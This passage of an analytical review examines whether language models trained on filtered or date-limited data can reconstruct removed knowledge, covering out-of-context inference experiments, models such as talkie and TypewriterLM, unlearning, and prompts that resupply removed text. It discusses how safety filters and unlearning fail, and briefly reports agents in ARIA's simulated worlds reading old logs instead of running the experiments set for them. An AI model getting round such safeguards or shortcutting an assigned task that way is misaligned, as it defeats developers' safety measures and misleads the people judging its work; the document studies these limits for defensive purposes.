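| Task | What a training document shows | What the model must infer | Result | Without the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | Researchers could tell which bias a copy had trained on, from its answer probabilities, for 22 of 24 copies | 12 of 24 |
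| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The rule, such as "subtract 1" | About 65% for x − 1, nothing for x + 5 | About 5% |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Which two of five functions produced all the examples | Low, but above the baseline | At most 10% |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% | At most 50% |

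The coin result is weaker than it looks because every copy of the model preferred the answer 80%, whatever the coin's true bias. Copies trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to tell most of the copies apart. Even so, each copy must have combined information from many documents, because distinguishing a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

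With functions, the models sometimes inferred the kind of rule but not the number in it. For x + 5, they often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. In another run they correctly described x + 883, so unusual numbers can't be the difficulty. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that results for single functions are partly noise. A partly correct inference like x + 3 could still raise a filtered model's score on a multiple-choice test, even if the exact value is what matters.

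GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. They left out the functions task because of its cost. On coins, mixtures and parity, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples of the training documents, so its advantage came from drawing conclusions from the clues. For instance, it could tell biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-3.5 could not, but it was no better at stating how strong the bias was.

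This is only limited evidence about size, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the two models and may fine-tune them differently. Treutlein and colleagues therefore say only that the ability may improve with scale. In the only comparison between models of known size, they repeated the parity task on two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and neither was clearly better. The smaller version did better when asked directly for a hidden value, while the larger one did better when it had to use the value in a short program.

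### Acting on a description

An earlier experiment tested a better range of model sizes but required an easier kind of inference. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One, Pangolin, always answers in German. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the seven chatbots' replies, and then asked the models to reply as one of them. This resembles a filter that removes worked examples of a skill but leaves descriptions of it.

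The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, couldn't act on a description after training on 300 identical copies of it. Its accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. Accuracy rose to 17% when they used 300 different paraphrases instead. It rose further when they added examples of three other chatbots following their own descriptions, which may have taught the model to act on descriptions.

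The next table gives the results with both aids for four GPT-3 models, in order of size. It shows the average over all seven chatbots and the scores for three of them.

| Model | All seven | Repeats a fixed sentence | Gives a word's opposite | Gives a country's calling code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
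| Davinci (largest) | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% |

Accuracy clearly rises with model size, and Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with other wordings of the question and another set of tasks. But nearly all of the smallest model's 10% came from repeating a memorised sentence. Smaller models were also worse at these tasks when the prompt described the tasks, so part of the rise reflects general skill. Even the smallest model could learn to recite the descriptions perfectly, and the larger models were mainly better at acting on them.

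Davinci never answered in German in this test. But GPT-3 models answered most questions in German in a harder test that required two facts and used a different wording. A model may therefore have made an inference that a particular question doesn't reveal, so a low score on one test is weak evidence that a filtered model has reconstructed nothing.

### Naming a chatbot from its replies

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task on newer models. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on descriptions of three chatbots. They then put examples of one chatbot's replies into the conversation and asked the model to name that chatbot.

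GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after seeing at least one reply in German, so the German replies account for about 35 points. It failed to infer the names of the other two chatbots from their replies. After seeing replies made of words that begin with vowels, as Axolotl's do, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of inferring any of the three names.

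A second experiment gave clearer evidence that descriptions had influenced the larger model. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy that hadn't learned them took all seven. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini. If this holds more widely, descriptions that a filter misses could make it quicker to teach a larger model the removed skill later. Imran and colleagues suspect that size explains the difference between the models, but they could compare only two models, and they ran this experiment with a single chatbot.

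### Two facts learned apart

Deducing a removed fact often requires joining two others, such as Neptune's distance and the speed of light. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested the simplest case, in which the answer to one question is the subject of the next. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to teach the models how to join facts. For the other 243, the models saw the two facts only in separate documents.

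Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was hardly more probable than one picked at random from the other answers.

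One possible cause is that a model processes text through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order and the models still failed. They suspect that training teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer and to recognise "Hay" in a question, but doesn't connect the two internally. The model can solve this by writing the name down and then reading it.

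The models also sometimes succeeded without written steps when both facts were in the same training document. They could also join an invented fact to one they already knew from pretraining. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about Scala's real creator without naming the language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real fact for only about 65% of them, so it was right on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew that fact. The question about the food of City 50337 worked the same way, since GPT-3.5 already knew what people eat in France.

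Real facts are harder to use as a test because a model may answer from words it has often seen together, and this also makes filters hard to judge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it has often seen her name near that country's, without using the year. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues report that the gap between immediate and step-by-step answers to questions about real facts may narrow as models get larger, but they can't rule out such shortcuts.

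These results suggest that a filter takes a greater risk by permitting one page with both halves of a deduction than by permitting two pages with one half each. They offer little reassurance about models that write out their reasoning. However, the combined questions also specified which facts to join. A user who asks for a removed fact may not know which facts imply it, so the model would have to find those facts as well as join them.

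### From planted hints to a filtered training set

The clues in these experiments were far more concentrated than real adjacent data. Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 documents for each city and almost nothing else. That many documents would be about one in 81,000 of the 410 million web documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their biology models. Berglund and colleagues tested a much milder dilution by mixing ordinary web text into their chatbot documents. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the mixture. So the clues don't have to make up most of the training data, but the model was still trained on 300 paraphrases of every description. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the permitted text contains only a handful of clues, as may be the case for a specialist fact.

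The code name on each document also identified which clues belonged together. A filter that deletes every page about gallium deletes its name too, so nothing marks the remaining pages as clues to one missing metal. The mixture task is closer to this situation because its functions had no names, and it was one of GPT-3.5's worst tasks. Even there, all the documents had a similar format, which helped connect them.

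The biggest difference is probably that training rewards a model for learning where City 50337 is, because knowing the location helps it predict the next distance more accurately. Knowing gallium's density doesn't help in this way with pages about gallium's neighbours, so training on those pages doesn't push the model to work it out. The city experiment therefore shows that models can infer a hidden cause of the text they train on, which is easier than inferring a fact that the text only implies.

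The models had also learned the answers in another form before the experiment began. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on extensive text about Paris and only had to link a new name to it. A well-filtered model may have no such knowledge of a removed subject. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since GPT-3 could already write German, and they suggest unfamiliar tasks as a harder test. The function x + 883 is a partial exception, because the model had probably seen few examples of it. But the function is built from familiar parts, and it lets the model predict the training documents exactly.

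Finally, the clues were always enough to determine the answer, while the text that filtering leaves in often isn't. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because the inferences would be much more complex.

### More text and stronger models

Small fine-tuning experiments may underestimate what pretraining would do. Pretraining supplies far more text, which states many facts in hundreds of wordings, much like the paraphrases that GPT-3 needed. Treutlein and colleagues think the variety of pretraining data could help a model infer hidden facts, though the many irrelevant documents could also get in the way. Berglund and colleagues similarly expect a larger and more varied training set to make the relevant facts harder to find, but to give the model a richer picture of the world to fit them into. The best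 evidence that fine-tuning experiments underestimate pretraining comes from Balesni and colleagues, who found that models failed to join two facts from fine-tuning but sometimes joined one of them to a fact from pretraining.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also hide what a model has learned. After training on parities, the models answered many questions with just a 0 or 1, so Treutlein and colleagues had to add examples of the desired kind of answer to some test prompts. The models' scores may therefore understate how much they had inferred.

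The experiments on cities, chatbots and chains also used old models. The strongest was GPT-4o, from May 2024, and frontier models have improved greatly since. In most of the comparisons, the larger or newer model made more of the inferences, so chance-level scores from 2024 don't establish a limit on current models.

However, a model that is better at inference can still draw false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model that learns Alice lives in Paris and concludes that she speaks French. The paper argues that the same mechanism produces false conclusions when two things occur together in the training data without one causing the other. If the people in the training data who live in Paris also owned cats, the model might conclude that Alice has a cat. A filtered model that draws more conclusions about a removed subject could therefore give more wrong answers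 along with the right ones, and a user without a reference text might be unable to tell them apart.

The reply is convincing about models' ability but less convincing about filtering. More pretraining text can add clues, and a stronger model can use them better, but neither change rewards the model for working out facts that don't help it predict the permitted text. The pretraining results are also mixed. Adjacent data helped the larger protein models but had no clear benefit for O'Brien and colleagues' text model.

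A closer test would plant clues to invented facts in the pretraining data of models of several sizes. Researchers could vary the number of clues, avoid linking them with a shared name, and include facts that follow from the clues but don't help a model predict the clues' text. If larger models recovered such facts from a few scattered clues, that would support the worry about filtering much more strongly than the existing experiments do.

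## Models that reach knowledge newer than their training data

A date-limited model, whose training text stops at a chosen year, allows a rough version of such a test. Its training text contains no later discoveries but still includes much of the material that led to them. A limit of 1870, for example, would exclude gallium, first isolated in 1875, and its neighbour germanium, discovered in 1886. The densities of gallium's other three neighbours would remain, and their average, 5.7, is still close to gallium's 5.9.

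A date limit removes much more than a filter aimed at one subject, and it leaves different clues. A developer who filters out virology keeps the rest of today's biology, often written by people who knew the virology and built on it. A model whose training data ends in 1870 has only what was written before a later discovery. If date-limited models can rediscover something from so few clues, models trained with a subject filter can probably reconstruct what was removed too. They may be able to do so even if date-limited models fail.

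*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a stricter test but reports no experiment. The test would remove a known result from a trained model, along with its supporting lemmas, its paraphrases and anything that implies it in several steps. It would then check whether the model can derive the result again from permitted axioms. Because the model had already learned the result, a success might only mean that the removal had failed. A date-limited model avoids this problem if its training data really contains no text from after the cutoff date.

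### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest date-limited model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Training took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their biology models.

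Levine and colleagues also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and compute as talkie. They report that talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on factual knowledge. Excluding questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap in factual knowledge.

The other half probably has little to do with the date limit. Every pre-1931 text had to be transcribed from paper, and older text-recognition software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple clean-up raised this to 70%. The two sets of training text also cover different subjects, so the gap between talkie and its twin does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

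### Python from examples

Talkie's best-known test concerns computer programming, a skill that hardly existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave short problems in Python, a modern programming language, to pairs of old-text and modern models trained with increasing amounts of compute. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model got 100 attempts at each problem and received credit if any of them worked. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would get credit about 63% of the time.

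The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but Levine and colleagues found that they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The old-text models' correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. When asked for the decoding function, talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

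Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies with small variations could also produce the right sign in one of 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts contained the minus sign would help to decide between these explanations. The idea was also hardly new in 1930, since people had long used ciphers of this kind and knew that subtraction undoes addition. The prompt supplied the notation, which talkie lacked.

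The test measures in-context learning. For a developer who filters out a hazardous skill, it is evidence that a model can begin to pick up a missing skill from a few worked examples, and that this gets easier with scale. At its scale, though, talkie still wrote only trivial programs. The test can't show whether a model would arrive at the skill with no examples, which is what reconstruction would require. Levine and colleagues suggest harder tests of that kind, such as whether a model could arrive at the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

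### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as free of contamination "by construction", but talkie is contaminated. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, some with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to catch documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If both were trained on the same text, the larger model learned more from the documents the classifier missed, as larger versions of GPT-2 probably did from the French left in their training data.

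Even so, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered no when asked directly whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model can evidently learn facts about a war and still answer that it will not happen, so a tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked.

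Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage more systematically. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a collection of 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. They gave several date-limited models a short description of each of 1,744 historical events and asked for the year and an explanation. Another language model judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed one required only some correct information.

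| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The figures are for versions trained to answer questions. GPT-1900 is a smaller model by another developer, with 3.29 billion parameters.

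TypewriterLM recalled only one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff (0.1%), but by the same strict standard it recalled only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked facts about as well as legitimate ones, its training text covered roughly 1% of the later events by the strict standard (0.1 divided by 6.2, allowing for rounding) and 3% by the relaxed one. The relaxed figure may be too high, because a model can sometimes guess a correct detail from the description. A stronger model trained on the same text would probably recall more of the leaked facts.

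Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their source. The library's catalogue dates a journal or series by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. The model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series begun in 1882. An earlier version's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 came from the journal of the House of Representatives, begun in 1789. The Decoder describes other routes, such as a new preface in a 1960 edition of a 1925 book.

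Models can also reproduce leaked facts inaccurately. The minerals volume dates the Czechoslovak republic to October 18, 1918, but TypewriterLM gave November 27. This error is almost certainly a garbled memory, though it could be mistaken for an approximate answer reached by reasoning. Nothing written by 1913 implies that Czechoslovakia would become a republic in late 1918.

Arbitrary details can help show whether a model read a fact or inferred it. No text from before 1913 determines the year diplomats would found the International Labour Organization, so when TypewriterLM correctly answered 1919, it had almost certainly read the date somewhere, although Luo and colleagues haven't found the source. Physical laws are harder to trace. If a model with a 1900 cutoff explained that light delivers energy in packets, it might have inferred this from experiments or read it in a misdated journal.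 If it also called the packets "photons", a name physicists adopted in the 1920s, it must have read later text.

Researchers often also check a date limit by measuring a model's surprisal, or how poorly it predicts a text, on descriptions of later events. TypewriterLM's surprisal, in bits per byte of text, is 30% higher for events after 1913 than for earlier ones. Such a rise is weak evidence of a clean limit. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese limited to text from before 1840, compared surprisal at earlier and later years in historical annals and reported a 9% rise even for a model whose training collection contained those annals. GPT-1900's surprisal rises by 40% after 1900, even though the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", according to the developer's notes for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

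Filtering by date lets some later text through, even though a date is a simple criterion that a librarian has usually already recorded. A developer filtering out hazardous knowledge faces the same problem with a harder criterion, because deciding whether a page belongs to dual-use virology requires judgement.

### Lessons from modern models

Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining. A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to hold a conversation, commonly with help from a modern model. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce answers more like the highly rated ones. They then trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and the earlier 7-billion version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites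 after this process.

The developer of Mr. Chatterbox, another model trained on old text, had two modern models write its practice conversations. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, thinks this weakens the claim that the model contains nothing from after 1899.

A model used as a judge can teach another model facts without stating them. Suppose a modern model scores explanations of an experiment written by a model trained only on old text. If the judge gives even slightly higher scores to answers that resemble modern physics, thousands of rounds of scoring will move the older model towards modern physics. The older model would appear to have rediscovered that physics, although the information came from the judge.

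Luo and colleagues limited this risk by allowing only answers built from the words of a pre-1913 source passage plus a short list of function words. A modern model still helped write some of the questions and select the answers. Their results show why developers accept the risk. By the strict standard, Talkie recalled 2.9% of earlier events before conversational training and 34.5% after it. Most of that knowledge must have been in the model already, but the share of later events it showed some knowledge of also rose, from 0.3% to 0.9%. Conversational training could have added those facts or just made them easier for the model to state.

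### Attempts at rediscovery in physics

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity is an attractive test because Einstein needed little new data, while most discoveries depend on new measurements, which a model can't get from old text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving such a model only earlier observations and consistency requirements, then checking whether it invents principles similar to Einstein's.

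GPT-1900's developer tried something easier, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The developer first trained the model on pre-1900 text and physics books, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train it to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain certain observations. These include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the glow of hot objects. The developer gives this version a score of 0.58 and calls it an earlier milestone on the way to a better one.

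That score is poor evidence of rediscovery. The prompt already identifies which observations matter, and finding them is a large part of a discovery. The reward steers the model towards answers that somebody judged to be right. The developer also chose the version from training with the highest test score, which inflates the result. And this version seems to be built on the standard base model, whose training data includes some later text.

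Researchers sometimes ask a modern model to imagine that it lives in the past, which is far cheaper than training a new one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognizing names can matter. It gave a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI two rival explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation, the kind of step Einstein took when he gave Hendrik Lorentz's equations a new meaning. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with every name disguised, when guessing would give 50%.

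| Episode | Named | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |

The model still did well on relativity in disguised form because it could recognize the theory's characteristic square root. It can't have read about the invented episodes, yet it did far better on them with names than without, so the names must also have supplied meaning that helped it reason. Memory therefore explains only part of the drop in performance when the names were removed. Still, testing a filtered model with famous examples risks measuring whether it recognizes them rather than whether it can reconstruct the missing knowledge.

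Some researchers think language models lack an ability that rediscovery requires. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but can't invent a new kind of explanation. His main example is general relativity. Newton's physics fitted almost all the data in 1911, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts. The known exception was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A model trained to reduce its errors would have had little reason to overturn physics because of this anomaly, and would probably have proposed an undiscovered planet too. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions.

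This concession matters more for filtering than the thesis does. Hazardous knowledge usually consists of known methods applied to a particular case, along with details that somebody had to measure, and it rarely resembles a revolution in physics. If Zahavy is right, a filter that leaves the starting assumptions in the training data does little to stop a model from deriving what follows from them. He also accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. That ability may be enough to fill many gaps.

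A date-limited model can also fail because it doesn't understand the question. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The models trained on old text are also far less capable than frontier models, so their failures are weak evidence of what a frontier model could infer from the same text.

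### Frontier models on unsolved problems

There isn't enough 1911 text to train a frontier model. Unsolved problems also test whether a model can reach knowledge missing from its training data, since no document contains the answers. The cleanest examples come from mathematics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had gone unsolved for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

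A proof follows from its axioms, so only a model's ability limits which proofs it can find. The Erdős results show that this ability has improved greatly since GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step. If removed knowledge can be deduced from what remains, a developer shouldn't count on a filter to keep it from a system of this kind. But the system can use Lean to check each proof immediately and discard any number of failures, whereas a user would have to carry out a reconstructed laboratory method to confirm that it works. The nine successes also don't establish a success rate, which would depend on how many problems the system tried.

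Without such a checker, it is harder to know whether a model has succeeded. A physicist who worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, published a new approach to quantum gravity in November 2026. IO+ reports that one specialist pointed to problems introduced by the AI and another called the work a publicity stunt.

*GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with definite answers, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. In several cases, the physicists grading the answers marked Astra's wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for the differential equation behind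 a given curve, but its wording was ambiguous.

Turning off internet access made little difference to the scores, so the models were mostly working from their weights. The physicists think the models may have absorbed much of the scientific literature and can reproduce the formulas they need. The physicists also can't rule out an influence from training data. The problems tested known methods, which a subject filter would remove. The result therefore shows a good deal about how far a frontier model can get when it knows the methods and lacks only the answer, but much less about a model that never learned the methods.

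People may also help a model more than they realise by choosing the problem. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger describes bringing OpenAI a question about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. His collaborators had failed to solve it, but understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a new answer, an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the proof and writing it up. Someone who doesn't know the subject removed from a model's training data may not know which question to ask.

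The benchmark *AInstein* (2025) gives models research problems from papers published after the models' training data ends. It scores separately whether a proposed solution works and whether it matches the published one. A filter has failed if the model finds any solution that works, so a test that looks only for the removed answer could miss the failure. Another benchmark, *EurekaBench* (2026), had AI agents run experiments and propose mechanisms for what they observed. The agents beat human scientists at predicting results but did much worse at drawing scientific insight from them. Their weakness at insight is only mildly reassuring, since someone could misuse a prediction without understanding it. Running experiments also gave the agents information that a model working only from permitted text doesn't have.

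### The enzyme dispute

Agents will also use an answer that someone has left where they can find it. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, built simulated worlds with hidden rules and asked agents to discover the rules by experiment. In early runs the agents could see old logs, and they sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting. The researchers could spot this because they controlled everything the agents could see.

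Outside a simulation, it can be much harder to tell whether a model inferred new knowledge or was given it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have inferred something the group had not. But if the findings were in the prompt and already contained the answer, Claude read it there, even if no one outside the group knew it.

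Even if no published paper contains an answer, the model may have taken it from unpublished notes that a user pasted in or from a colleague's draft. To tell whether the model inferred the answer, an investigator would need the full record of what people gave the model, including any files and search results, and would have to compare that record with the claimed discovery step by step.

Until someone does that, the dispute is weak evidence that models can reconstruct hazardous knowledge. But the Copenhagen group's account suggests that people who work on a subject filtered out of the training data could give the model their own notes on it, and a capable model might then help them go beyond those notes.

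## Filtered models given the missing text

A filtered model doesn't need to infer a removed answer if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this helps their filtered biology models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget domain. Each question had to have a single right answer that an expert would know without the abstract. A non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (open-book).

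The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test. It scored much higher on the open-book test, nearly matching the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book test to using a search tool with perfect retrieval, because the prompt contained no misleading or conflicting passages.

They suggest that the unfiltered model kept a small lead because the best answers draw on both the weights and the prompt. This could happen even if the two models read equally well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each finds the stated answer 80% of the time, and the unfiltered model also remembers 30% of the answers from training. When it fails to find an answer in the text, it can use its memory, which raises its score to 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 86%, leaving guesses aside. The filtered model stays at 80%. A gap of a few points therefore needn't mean that the filtered model understood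 the abstracts less well.

The test measures whether a model can find a stated answer, which may take little understanding. If the prompt states that gallium has a density of 5.9 and only one of the choices is 5.9, a model can pick it even if it has learned nothing about gallium or density. Answering whether gallium sinks in a liquid with a density of 6 would take more understanding. The test didn't require the models to combine several papers, plan an experiment or detect that a paper was wrong. Claude was also told to write questions that the abstract made trivial, so any model that reads competently was likely to get a high open-book score.

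Text on the same subject seems to help much less if it doesn't contain the answer. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues showed the models 16 other questions with their answers before each new question, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. The abstracts therefore probably helped because they contained the answers, not just because they introduced the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the missing text may gain little from the model, since they could use the search tool themselves. Their own questions are an example, since anyone with the abstract could answer them without a model. But the point holds only if the person can read and use what they find. Someone with 400 papers, many in an unfamiliar technical language, may need a great deal of help.

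### Tigers, cats and zebras

A prompt can also supply a removed concept without stating every answer that depends on it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this to argue that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself control what the model does. The paper is about unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove knowledge after training. Ideal unlearning would produce the same model as training on perfectly filtered data, so if the argument holds against ideal unlearning, it also holds against filtering.

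Their example is a model that mustn't reason about tigers. It has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. After the developer removes the tiger concept completely, the model still needs ears, eyes and tails to recognise cats, and size and stripes to recognise zebras. Those features together define a tiger, so a user can describe a big striped cat under any name and the model can reason about it.

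The argument has three conditions: permitted tasks must depend on the knowledge that makes up the removed concept, the model must be able to reason with a concept described only in the prompt, and somebody must be able to supply that description. The first condition is the problem of adjacent data again. The second is a form of in-context learning, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description.

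The tiger example makes the description look easy to supply, because a few familiar words define a tiger completely. Other knowledge takes more. In the earlier example of the museum vase, the permitted text narrowed the inventory number to ten candidates and left an uncertainty of 3.3 bits. If P is the prompt, the entropy floor becomes

H(Y) − I(Y; S, P),

so a prompt lowers the floor only by as much as it adds about the number. A user who describes the vase's shape and colour adds nothing. To get the right number reliably, they would have to supply the missing 3.3 bits, and a user who can do that already knows the number. A removed recipe for goat's cheese falls in between. One sentence about acid might be enough for the model to work out the curdling step, but the user would have to tell it about the eleven weeks in the cellar.

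Shumailov and colleagues are right that filtering can't guarantee that a model will be unable to use removed knowledge. Their argument doesn't establish how much a user gains, because a user who needs arbitrary facts has to supply them in the prompt. They report no experiment, but they claim that with the right prompt, a model that has lost some knowledge will give about the same outputs as the original model. The open-book test supports this claim when a short text states the answer, at least for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

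Small filtered models can do badly even when the prompt contains a removed term. Rathi and Radford found that their models with 1.8 billion parameters could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them. One model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". This suggests that a small model needs much more than the name of a removed concept to reason about it. It doesn't test the tiger argument directly, because the models were given questions rather than descriptions.

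### Unlearned models and supplied text

Unlearned models don't always use a supplied text as readily as filtered models do. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives examples of unlearned models failing to answer a question even though the prompt contained an explicit and correct text. The paper proposes adding a term to the unlearning objective that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's when the prompt contains such a text. Models trained with this term used the text better and still failed to answer without it.

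The paper treats the failure to read as a defect. That makes sense if the purpose is to stop a model from reciting private information, because a user who pastes in a document usually wants the model to read it. For a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, the same failure is useful protection, but filtering doesn't provide it. In either case, closed-book results are a poor guide to what a model can do when given the text.

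A more detailed test would vary how closely the supplied text relates to the question. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes such a design for models that have unlearned biology or cybersecurity. Some prompts contain different amounts of text from the forget domain, the retain domain or Wikipedia, and others contain different numbers of solved questions from the forget domain or just outside it. The design is meant to test whether context can "nudge" a model into recovering knowledge that unlearning only suppressed.

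The same design could test whether filtered models reconstruct the missing knowledge or just read it from the prompt. If only forget-domain text raised the score, the models would probably be reading the answers. If permitted biology text that didn't state the answers also raised it, the models would be inferring them from related material in the prompt. Running the test at several model sizes would show whether larger models can infer the answers from less text or from more distant hints.

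### Finding a passage and using it

With a search tool, nobody has to choose the right text for the model. The model has to find it first, and the chance that a search leads to the right answer is roughly

P(finds the text) × P(uses it correctly, once found).

A model that finds the right passage 70% of the time, and uses it correctly 80% of those times, will answer 56% of questions correctly this way. The test with abstracts always gave the model the right passage, so the first figure was 100%.

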